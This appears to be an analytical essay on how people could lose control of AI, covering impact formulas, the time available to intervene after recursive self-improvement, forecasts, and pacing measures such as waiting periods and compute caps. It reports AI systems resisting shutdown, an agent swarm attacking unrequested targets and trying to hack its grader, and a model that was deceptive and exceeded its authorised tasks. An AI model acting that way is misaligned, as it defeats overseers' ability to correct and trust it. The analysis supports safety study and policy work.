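A system that never resists cannot be beyond human control in this sense, however intelligent it is. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a system could resist without being hostile. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add that developers train an AI system until it behaves well rather than writing its aims into it, and it may end up with aims that nobody chose.

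Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, leaves aims aside and asks what determines how much effect a system can have on the world. Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, gives a system three scores between 0 and 1. Intelligence, I, is how well it picks out the ideas worth testing. Knowledge, K, is what it already knows that is useful for the task. Access, C, covers everything that its permissions, tools and physical connections allow it to do. (Luuk's own word for this is "control".)

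Impact = I × K × C + K × C + C

The first term stands for new discoveries, the second for applying known methods, and the third for the direct use of whatever the system is connected to. Since C appears in every term, the formula equals C × (1 + K + I × K), so a system without access has no impact. If a system has all the relevant knowledge, raising its intelligence from 0 to 1 raises its impact from 2C to 3C, an increase of only 50%.

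That last result comes from how Luuk wrote the formula, not from measurement, and Luuk offers the formula only as a minimal sketch. It also takes access as given, although an intelligent system might find ways to get more, a possibility Luuk treats separately. The formula leaves out the number of copies, their speed and people's dependence on them.

### Three test cases

Three invented systems show how these factors can come apart.

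| | Isolated genius | A million fast experts | Indispensable clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Far above any person | That of a human expert | Modest |
| Access | None | Varies | Runs essential services |
| Copies and speed | One copy | A million, at 30 times human speed | A few copies |
| Can people stop it? | Yes | Depends on access and on who owns the computers | Yes, but at a cost they may refuse to pay |

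The first system reasons better than anyone alive, but it runs on a computer with no network connection, and nobody acts on its output. Anyone in the room can turn it off. It is useless to its owners unless they read its answers and act on some of them, which already gives it some access. Luuk notes that commercial pressure pushes companies to give AI systems broad permissions. The system might also persuade someone to connect it, but in Luuk's view the danger then depends on how much access one person can grant. If a connection needs approval from two people who check independently, persuading one of them is not enough. So people control this system for as long as it stays isolated, and we can't tell from its intelligence how long that will be.

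The second system consists of a million copies, none of them a better thinker than a human expert. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. For 30,000 experts, that is 300,000 years of work. A million copies running at 30 times human speed would put in the same number of hours in less than four days.

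More hours of work don't always produce proportionally more results, since many problems can't be split a million ways. But the copies' speed still matters for control. If officials need a week to agree on a response, the copies have the equivalent of seven months to work. People could still stop them easily if they all ran in one company's data centres and the company was willing to cut the power. Stopping them would be much harder if thousands of organisations in many countries ran the copies and all had to act together. Control also depends on whether the copies share the same aims. Genewein and colleagues think large groups of AI systems might cooperate far more closely than people do, or might compete as firms do in a market.

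Thorstad cites two advocates of the singularity hypothesis, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whose minimum target is a hundred to a thousand times human intelligence. Judging by the example of the million experts, people could lose control to a system far below that level.

The third system is no more intelligent than a competent clerk. It schedules a country's electricity, hospital supplies and payments, and the staff who used to do this by hand have left. It does not resist being turned off, and the off switch works, so people are still in control by a strict reading of the definition. But if turning it off would close the hospitals, they might tolerate a great deal of bad behaviour before doing so. It makes more sense to say that people can stop a system only if they would accept the consequences. By that standard, they lose control of this system when the last backup is gone, even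 though its intelligence has not changed.

Luuk compares such cases to rulers of ordinary ability who inherit an autocratic state and do enormous harm with it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a milder example in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025): air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the enormous costs of not modernising it. Old radar equipment has no aims, so this dependence is expensive but not a loss of control. The same dependence on an AI system that had picked up the wrong aims would be dangerous.

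### Losing control after progress has flattened

If losing control depends on how many copies of a system are running and how much people rely on them, it could happen after the systems have stopped getting smarter. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work is falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They expect falling costs to spread AI through the economy even if the best systems gain no new abilities.

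Suppose ability stops rising when a company can afford to run 10,000 copies of an expert-level system. If costs keep falling fourfold a year, the same budget will pay for a million copies a little over three years later. Much of that fall comes from better software, which might stop improving when ability does. With better chips alone, which give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, reaching a million copies would take 11 years. It would take three and a half years if spending on chips also kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as it has over the past decade.

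A plateau in ability therefore protects people only if they also limit what AI systems can reach and how much society depends on them. A plateau would make this easier, because people could study a system that was no longer changing, find its faults and build backups. But they might not do so. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe schools, hospitals and power grids as under-defended against AI-assisted attacks, and call governments' efforts to strengthen them underwhelming.

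### Is human ability a ceiling?

The case for premise (3) would be strongest if AI levelled off near human ability, with few copies and little access, but there is no good reason to expect it to level off there. A human brain has to fit inside a head and runs on about 20 watts, while a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Bostrom pointed out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a computer chip completes billions of steps in the same time, and that nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres a second. Light travels about 375 kilometres in the time such a signal takes to cross a head.

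These figures compare components rather than intelligence, and one transistor operation does much less than one firing of a neuron. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this by supposing that a thousand transistor operations do the work of one firing. They estimate that a machine could still do human-quality thinking 10,000 times as fast as a person. The estimate shows what the hardware would allow if somebody knew how to write the program.

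Genewein and colleagues likewise think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least counting what groups of AI systems can do together. They expect diminishing returns or the supply of computing power to set the limit, and neither is particularly connected to the human brain. They also list advantages that grow with computing power and do not require any single system to be smarter than a person. Developers can copy a system along with everything it has learned, move it to a better computer, and combine the experience of many copies.

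Progress in game-playing programs did not slow noticeably at human level. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. The next year its successor AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself, beat that version 100 games to 0 after three days of training. In mathematics, AI has since answered questions that human mathematicians had left open. Genewein and colleagues' list of AI results from 2026 includes a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers.

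So AI systems can reason better than humans, at least where the rules are complete and a program can check the answer. But winning at Go gives a system no power over anyone, and as Luuk observes, proving a theorem gives it no physical control until someone builds something with the result.

Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. He thought a project whose system went from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks would probably gain such a lead, because no rival was likely to be at the same stage. With a slower transition, several projects might stay close enough to hold each other in check.

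People could lose control of a system long before it had an advantage of this kind. Some computer worms have kept circulating for years after people wanted them gone, though they have no intelligence and dominate nobody. So evidence that AI could not take over the world would not be enough to establish premise (3).

### Where extra intelligence may buy little

The best argument for premise (3) is that, above a fairly low level, more intelligence brings little more power. This claim is about what earlier sections called returns in use, and it could be true even if machine intelligence had no ceiling near the human level.

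For example, greater intelligence can't make up for missing measurements when predicting a chaotic system such as the weather, where small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends a useful forecast by only about 20 days, and a million times more accurately by about 40.

Narayanan and Kapoor think most important tasks have limits of this kind. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge of them. In slides of the same name for a World Bank conference, Narayanan sorts tasks by what limits human performance. He thinks most tasks are unlike chess, where the limit is the amount of calculation and computers easily pull ahead. In medical research the limit is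 missing knowledge, and in writing it is something intrinsic to the task.

The two predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested. If they are right about persuasion, an isolated AI, even a highly intelligent one, will find it hard to persuade people to connect it.

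The time experiments take is another limit. Genewein and colleagues note that experiments on living organisms, economies and societies have to run in real time unless a computer can simulate these systems accurately enough. To show how long confirmation can take, Luuk cites the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012.

Luuk models this with a simulated researcher who chooses one idea at a time to test. The researcher picks the best idea available with a probability equal to its intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. Suppose one idea in ten is good and each test takes a month.

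| Researcher | Intelligence score | Chance that a test succeeds | Average wait for a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 19% | 5.3 months |
| Superintelligent | 0.9 | 91% | 1.1 months |
| Perfect | 1 | 100% | 1 month |

A more intelligent researcher wastes less time on bad ideas but still needs a month to test a good one. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect researcher's pace depended almost entirely on the speed of the tests. It needed 902 units of time to make every available discovery when tests were slow, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster.

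The model may be too optimistic. Every researcher in it runs the same tests, but a clever one might design an experiment that settled ten questions at once. The researcher also works through ideas one by one, whereas a million copies could test thousands in parallel if they first obtained enough laboratories.

Laboratories cost money, and people have to build and supply them. An AI system with a brilliant plan still needs people or machines to carry it out, and people may refuse to cooperate once they see what it would lead to. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that researchers should study power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they think many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

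### How much these limits protect people

These limits apply to people too, so a system that can't foresee next year's elections is at no disadvantage against opponents who can't either. To escape control, it needs to do better than the people trying to stop it, and small advantages add up. A side with a 55% chance of winning each of 101 independent contests has about an 84% chance of winning most of them. Yudkowsky and Soares make the related point that it is easy to predict that a top chess program will beat an amateur, even though nobody can predict which moves it will make.

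Real conflicts are less orderly than a series of chess games. People might notice after the first few losses and shut the system down, if they still can. The disagreement over premise (3) is about whether a modest advantage in many small contests adds up to something people can't reverse, which the limits on prediction don't settle.

Slow experiments mostly support premise (4), because they may give people more time. Luuk calls a takeover fast if it happens within a couple of weeks and slow if it takes months or years, and argues mainly that a fast one is implausible where it depends on new physical technology. Luuk accepts that purely digital work is an exception, because software tests can run at the speed of computers. Even if Luuk is right, a system could still become unstoppable over a few years. Slow experiments would support premise (3) only if they limited the system's power until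 progress had flattened for good.

The need for resources and cooperation bears on premise (3) more directly, because people can decide how much of either to provide. In Luuk's simulation of digital research, a superintelligent system was 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the hundred possible advances needed outside approval, it was only 2.8 times as fast. The approvals delayed both systems, but the faster one lost more of its speed because it otherwise spent so little time waiting. These numbers come from an invented landscape of discoveries, not a real institution. They also assume that the system cannot get around the approvals. Luuk concedes that if every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence could find, restricting access is ultimately futile and only the superintelligence's aims can protect people.

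Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known argument is that organisations adopt new technology slowly, which gives everyone time to adjust. Slow adoption protects people less well from a system that resists human control. In 2026 they wrote that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of adoption. They were discussing people who misuse AI, but a hostile system would not have to wait for organisations to adapt either. Slow adoption does help in the case of the indispensable clerk, because services that have been slow to hand over their work can still do it themselves.

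### People with AI on their side

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the writer Scott Alexander argued against the idea that human ability is close to any limit. In a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he says that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible score in a forecasting contest, so it would be a strange coincidence if people had reached the maximum.

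Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they always meant human ability to include tools such as AI, not just the unaided brain. In their original essay, they deny that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people who have the help of AI. On this view, every advance in AI also raises human ability.

Alexander is right about the brain, and the reply gives the argument a stronger basis. But the reply works only if people control the AI that helps them. If a company uses one copy of a model to watch another and both have the same hidden fault, people with AI may be no better off than people without it. The disagreement therefore returns to premise (3), because Narayanan and Kapoor have to assume that people keep control of at least some systems as capable as the one they need to stop.

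They think this is achievable. In the guide they write that control is possible even over a system whose aims differ from what its developers wanted, and that it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They rely on limited permissions, monitoring and other ordinary engineering, spread across the many places where people use AI. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that such measures have worked on systems less capable than their makers, and that nobody gets to practise on a more capable one. Experience from past engineering can't settle this disagreement.

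The gap is narrower on recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it leads to superintelligence, because they think the bottlenecks are external. But they acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gives recursive self-improvement as an example.

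In a September 2026 note, Narayanan went further. He expects people to keep an essential role even if AI can do every research task that anyone can specify, because somebody has to do the ill-defined work between the tasks. He calls this bottleneck a good thing, since each point where people are involved is a chance to check what the systems are doing. He thinks the balance could break under "full" recursive self-improvement, with no people in the loop. He quotes OpenAI's warning that people could lose practical control over AI development if they no longer understood the research. Anthropic also accepts that full recursive self-improvement might make a loss of control more likely.

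One of the leading sceptics of superintelligence and two of the companies trying to build it therefore agree on where the danger lies. They leave open whether people will remain involved in the systems' decisions. If a system works at 30 times human speed, an hour spent waiting for a person's approval loses the work a person would do in 30 hours, and the loss grows as systems get faster. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that requiring a person to approve every action would usually fail, because the person would start approving everything or a less careful competitor would win. They favour lighter kinds of oversight, but those also take time, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to cut them.

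## How much time there would be, and whether it could be used

Premise (4) of the hopeful argument is that a slowdown would leave people enough time to respond, and that they would use it. They would have to notice the first warning, agree on a response and carry it out within the intervention window, before they lose control.

### The length of the window

The doubling-time formula gives a rough idea of how long the window might be. Suppose AI does all the research, computing power stays fixed, and software efficiency takes one month to double after the first warning. With λ = 1, each later doubling takes 19% longer than the last at r = 0.8 and 11% less time at r = 1.2. If people lose control after four doublings, the window at r = 0.8 is:

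1 + 1.19 + 1.41 + 1.68 = 5.3 months

After four doublings, chips that now run 10,000 AI researchers could run 160,000, and after ten they could run about 10 million. The table gives the window in months for four and ten doublings, and for a slower start.

| First doubling | Doublings before people lose control | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 4 | 5.3 | 4 | 3.4 |
| One month | 10 | 25 | 10 | 6.3 |
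| Three months | 4 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Three months | 10 | 74 | 30 | 19 |

If the danger is four doublings away and the first doubling takes a month, diminishing returns add little time. The window is less than two months longer when the loop is slowing down (r = 0.8) than when it is speeding up (r = 1.2). If the danger is ten doublings away, it is a year and a half longer. So even if premise (2) is true, it helps much only when the dangerous level is far above the level at which people first notice a problem.

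The starting speed matters about as much as r. If the first doubling takes three months instead of one, every window is three times as long. That gains more time than lowering r from 1.2 to 0.8 over four doublings, but somewhat less over ten. People also have more influence over the starting speed than over r, because a government can limit how much computing power goes into AI research but can't decide how quickly good ideas run out.

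The 25-month window would shrink by about half if people lost control after seven doublings instead of ten, because the last three take 12 months. People would also have less time to act if they noticed the warning late. If they need two of the four doublings to recognise it, they have 3.1 months left at r = 0.8 and 1.5 months at r = 1.2.

Nobody knows how many doublings separate a warning from the point where people lose control, since that point also depends on what AI systems have access to and how much people rely on them. The calculation shows which assumptions matter most, but it can't predict how much time people would have.

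### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, regularly forecasts when AI will take over AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened those forecasts on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happened in 2027, less than a year would separate them.

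They used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much each capability-index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
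| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced the forecasts most, and the factor of 1.7 relies on METR's rough guess about AI's share of the acceleration. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. A measurement that surprising may be wrong. A figure near the bottom of METR's range would have moved the forecasts much less. Lifland and colleagues also say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

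The group's forecasts have been too fast in some respects and too slow in others. *AI 2027* described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's final stage would have lasted from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%. By November, however, the group estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

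Forecast dates have moved a lot in a short time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in August that the group's dates had become only slightly earlier. At that point Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, he and his colleagues all thought it likely in 2027.

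Governments can't use a forecast that can move by about a year in three months to predict when a window of four or five months will open. The forecast is still a reason to prepare now, because it shows that the window might open soon.

Larger surveys of experts have given much later dates. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. A later panel of 205 experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that is competent across a wide range of tasks. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses both surveys to set the pace of a simulation that starts in 2026. Without any feedback from AI to AI research, the simulation reaches AGI in 2050.

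Burtsev then changes only the strength of that feedback. In every case, research gets harder at the same rate and ability has the same ceiling. Burtsev places AGI halfway to that ceiling and superintelligence four-fifths of the way.

| Feedback from AI to AI research | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| Weak | 21 | 53 |
| Moderate | 13 | 12 |
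| Strong | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Going from no feedback to very strong feedback cuts the time to AGI by a factor of about five, but it cuts the time between AGI and superintelligence by a factor of 160. Two people whose predicted dates for AGI are only a few years apart could therefore disagree enormously about how long people would have afterwards. Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate different outcomes, and nobody has measured the most important inputs. But the simulation shows that diminishing returns and a fixed ceiling are compatible with a window of less than six months.

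### Recognising the warning

People can use the window only if they know it has opened. Burtsev explains why a chart of AI progress might not show this. His model has a "reproduction number", like the number epidemiologists use to tell whether a disease will spread:

Reproduction number = boost to later research from a small gain in AI × share of that boost that reaches the next system ÷ rate at which research gets harder

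The effect of a small gain grows from one generation of AI to the next if this number is above 1, and fades if it is below 1. The number plays much the same role as the loop strength that Cunningham and colleagues estimated, but Burtsev adds the time each turn of the loop takes.

Progress does not speed up suddenly when the reproduction number passes 1. If the number reaches 1.1 and a full turn of the loop takes six months, the effect of a small gain can grow by at most 10% per turn, so it needs at least 3.6 years to double. During that time, progress might look like ordinary acceleration. At a reproduction number of 2, the same effect could double every six months.

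Fast progress does not prove that the loop amplifies itself. In Burtsev's simplest model, more staff and chips speed up research without changing the reproduction number. He therefore recommends measuring the parts of the loop directly, including how much a better model raises research productivity, how much of that gain reaches its successor, and how long each turn of the loop takes.

Someone measuring a single company could still miss a self-sustaining loop, because companies learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gets a further 0.4 from the other's. Neither company's loop would sustain itself alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, which is enough to sustain one.

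More fundamentally, Ord argues that measurements over a limited stretch of progress can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because slow progress could later become much faster, and fast progress much slower. A period in which each gain in ability leads to a larger one is only weak evidence of an explosion. Near the borderline between explosion and no explosion, tiny differences decide the long-run outcome, and measurements of intelligence are rough.

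A government can decide to intervene without knowing whether growth would go to infinity in a mathematical model. It does need to know whether a dangerous system could arrive before the government can respond. Short records are poor evidence on either question, because slowing and accelerating loops can look much alike for the first year.

Tests of the models themselves have become less informative too. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, a judgment based partly on further information from Anthropic. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research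 are also getting harder to measure. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, which means that models score too well on them to be told apart.

When tests saturate, companies have to rely more on judgement, and informed people can judge differently. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. For the August report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. Although both had access to extensive non-public data, they still disagreed over the company's early-warning threshold, which METR thought those models had plausibly crossed.

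Such a warning can take months to reach the public. Anthropic published its report about a month after 15 July, and METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. The shortest window in the earlier table is 3.4 months, or about 103 days. METR judged the risk to be low, so the delay did no known harm. But if the July models had been the first sign of a loop that fast, the window would have closed before people outside the company could read METR's warning.

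Companies can also overlook faults in their own safeguards. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous use.

Misbehaviour may be easier to recognise than a gradual speed-up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating them. Amodei writes that people could easily dismiss the incident because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

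If he is right, the first recognisable warning came no later than the summer of 2026. A swarm that had spread so widely might already be very hard to stop, so his 6 to 12 months can serve as a rough estimate of the time available to intervene. The estimate is one person's judgement, and he runs a company that competes with OpenAI, but he says similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

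### How fast companies and governments respond

A company can act quickly when its own tests find a clear fault. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal said the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up a release it could have sold, which is better evidence of willingness to act than a promise would be.

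But the decision was limited. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company that keeps a model from customers can also still use it for research, and the self-improvement loop runs inside the company. To interrupt the loop, OpenAI would have to stop its own researchers from using a model that helps them.

California requires large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours from January 2027, according to the Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If a company took the first month of the 103-day window to recognise a problem, California's deadline would leave officials at least 58 days, and New York's at least 70. But the deadlines cover safety incidents, so they may never apply if research speeds up for months without an accident.

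After a report, someone still has to decide what to do. The next table compares how long several steps have taken, or how long the law allows them to take.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Reporting an incident in New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Reporting an incident in California | 15 days |
| METR's published review of the models Anthropic had in July 2026 | 113 days |
| From an open letter by AI company staff to Anthropic's first limit on using new models for research | About 4 months |
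| International talks on autonomous weapons, up to the decision to draft rules | 13 years |

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter in the summer of 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that they asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Anthropic announced its limit on 30 November. So even a small voluntary step by one company took about as long as the whole window would last if control were four doublings away and the first doubling took a month.

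The weapons talks are the slowest case by far. Governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to begin developing rules for autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to write them. They have not decided whether the rules will be binding, according to the Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Governments might move faster in an obvious emergency. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) mentions one quicker step, a White House move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help the two governments notice incidents, but it would not require either side to stop anything.

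A window of a few months is therefore long enough for a company to withdraw a model or for officials to use powers they already have. It is probably too short to pass a new law and far too short to negotiate a treaty. Two years might be enough to pass a law. Unless the window is long, premise (4) depends mostly on what people put in place before the warning.

### Slowing the loop deliberately

People could also lengthen the window by slowing AI research before they have to. Amodei thought this made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that researchers needed to study. He compares studying those models to trying to learn about human psychology from bacteria. Current models do deceive and cheat, so researchers can now study these faults. He believes that spending an extra year or two on making systems behave as intended, before AI reaches critical levels, could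 greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Dario Amodei's main proposal for the self-improvement loop, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), is a waiting period before a company can use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. The period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it substantially. The company could keep doing research with older models, so development would not stop. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version.

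Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much delay each version would bring if companies kept to it throughout.

| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges. The estimate for 60 to 90 days also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, the longer waiting period would roughly double a window of four or five months. Anthropic also delayed a main training run by six weeks without stopping other research. In Lifland's model, this amounts to a delay of only two or three days, though he thinks that is slightly too low.

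A waiting period sets a minimum generation time. If every improvement had to wait 60 to 90 days before contributing to the next, the loop could complete at most four to six turns a year. Growth then could not be singular, by Ord's proof, although each turn could still bring a very large gain. In Burtsev's model, a longer turn also limits how fast the loop can amplify itself, no matter how many researchers or chips a company adds. With a reproduction number of 2, lengthening the turn from six months to nine increases the shortest possible doubling time by three months.

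Ord suggests that leading companies should have to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. Generation times are more practical to report than measures of intelligence because a company can work them out largely from dates. Reporting them would also reveal trouble that a capability chart might miss, since progress could soon speed up if generations are getting shorter, even if it still looks steady. Ord also lists other restrictions, including a limit on how much ability may rise per month and compulsory pauses at set levels, but these would need a reliable measure of ability, which evaluators are losing.

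Another option is to limit computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their chips, let an independent auditor check, and then move most of the chips away from research that makes models more capable, so that they could serve customers or support safety research instead. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In Burtsev's simplest model, a cap like this slows research without changing whether the loop amplifies itself.

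In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research at once and a waiting period does more in the long run. They also discuss a freeze, which would bar companies from doing AI research with any model above a chosen level of ability.

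Critics think Anthropic's commitment is far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing down slightly in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be needed once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, but the actual delay would be shorter because research would continue during the waits. Lifland welcomes the experiment as practice but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international agreement.

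Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and expects great benefits from the technology. He and Lifland differ mainly on how much time safety research needs. A compute cap might provide much of that time if a year or two is enough, but none of the measures above would provide nearly enough if the research takes many years.

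### Competition and enforcement

The usual objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) replies that the American advantage comes more from having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China than from being a few months ahead. As AI takes over more of the research, computing power increasingly determines how many researchers a country has.

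Larsen and Dean's figures allow a rough check. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable. If China did the same while American companies kept to a 15% cap, the United States would still have about twice as much computing power in capability research (9 × 0.15 = 1.35, against 1 × 0.64). But American companies compete with one another. If three of them shared the American total equally, each would have 0.45, less than China would have if it pooled its chips in one project. Parrack considers this possibility, as well as the risk that export controls on chips fail. The reply is therefore strong for the country as a whole but weaker for any single American company.

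If AI development slowed in the United States, it would probably slow in China too. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and worse methods to steal. They also think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, so the United States might not keep a rapid advance to itself.

Burtsev's simulations also suggest that openness, like rivalry, can shorten the window. When rival blocs put 20% more effort into research than in his reference case, they reached AGI first, after 9 years, and superintelligence 4.4 years later. Organisations that shared their advances freely put in 20% less effort than in the reference case and reached AGI slightly later, but then needed only 2.8 years to reach superintelligence. The inputs are invented, so the result shows only that openness could shorten the window.

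Enforcement may be the harder problem. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says nobody has settled what "pacing" means or how it would work. He expects governments to attempt it soon and warns that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one. A waiting period, for example, needs a rule for when a model is "significantly" more capable. A company could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, none of them significant on its own. Companies in the same country also can't easily agree among themselves to slow down, and Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

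To enforce a compute cap, auditors need a reliable measure of how chips are being used. In the longer version of their proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that basic disclosures would not be enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under pressure would look for loopholes. A company might label capability research as safety work or as service to customers. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with additional checks, which depend on detailed logs of which models each job used and how many hours it ran. If companies started keeping such logs only after a warning, auditors would spend part of the time left for intervention finding out how fast the research had been going.
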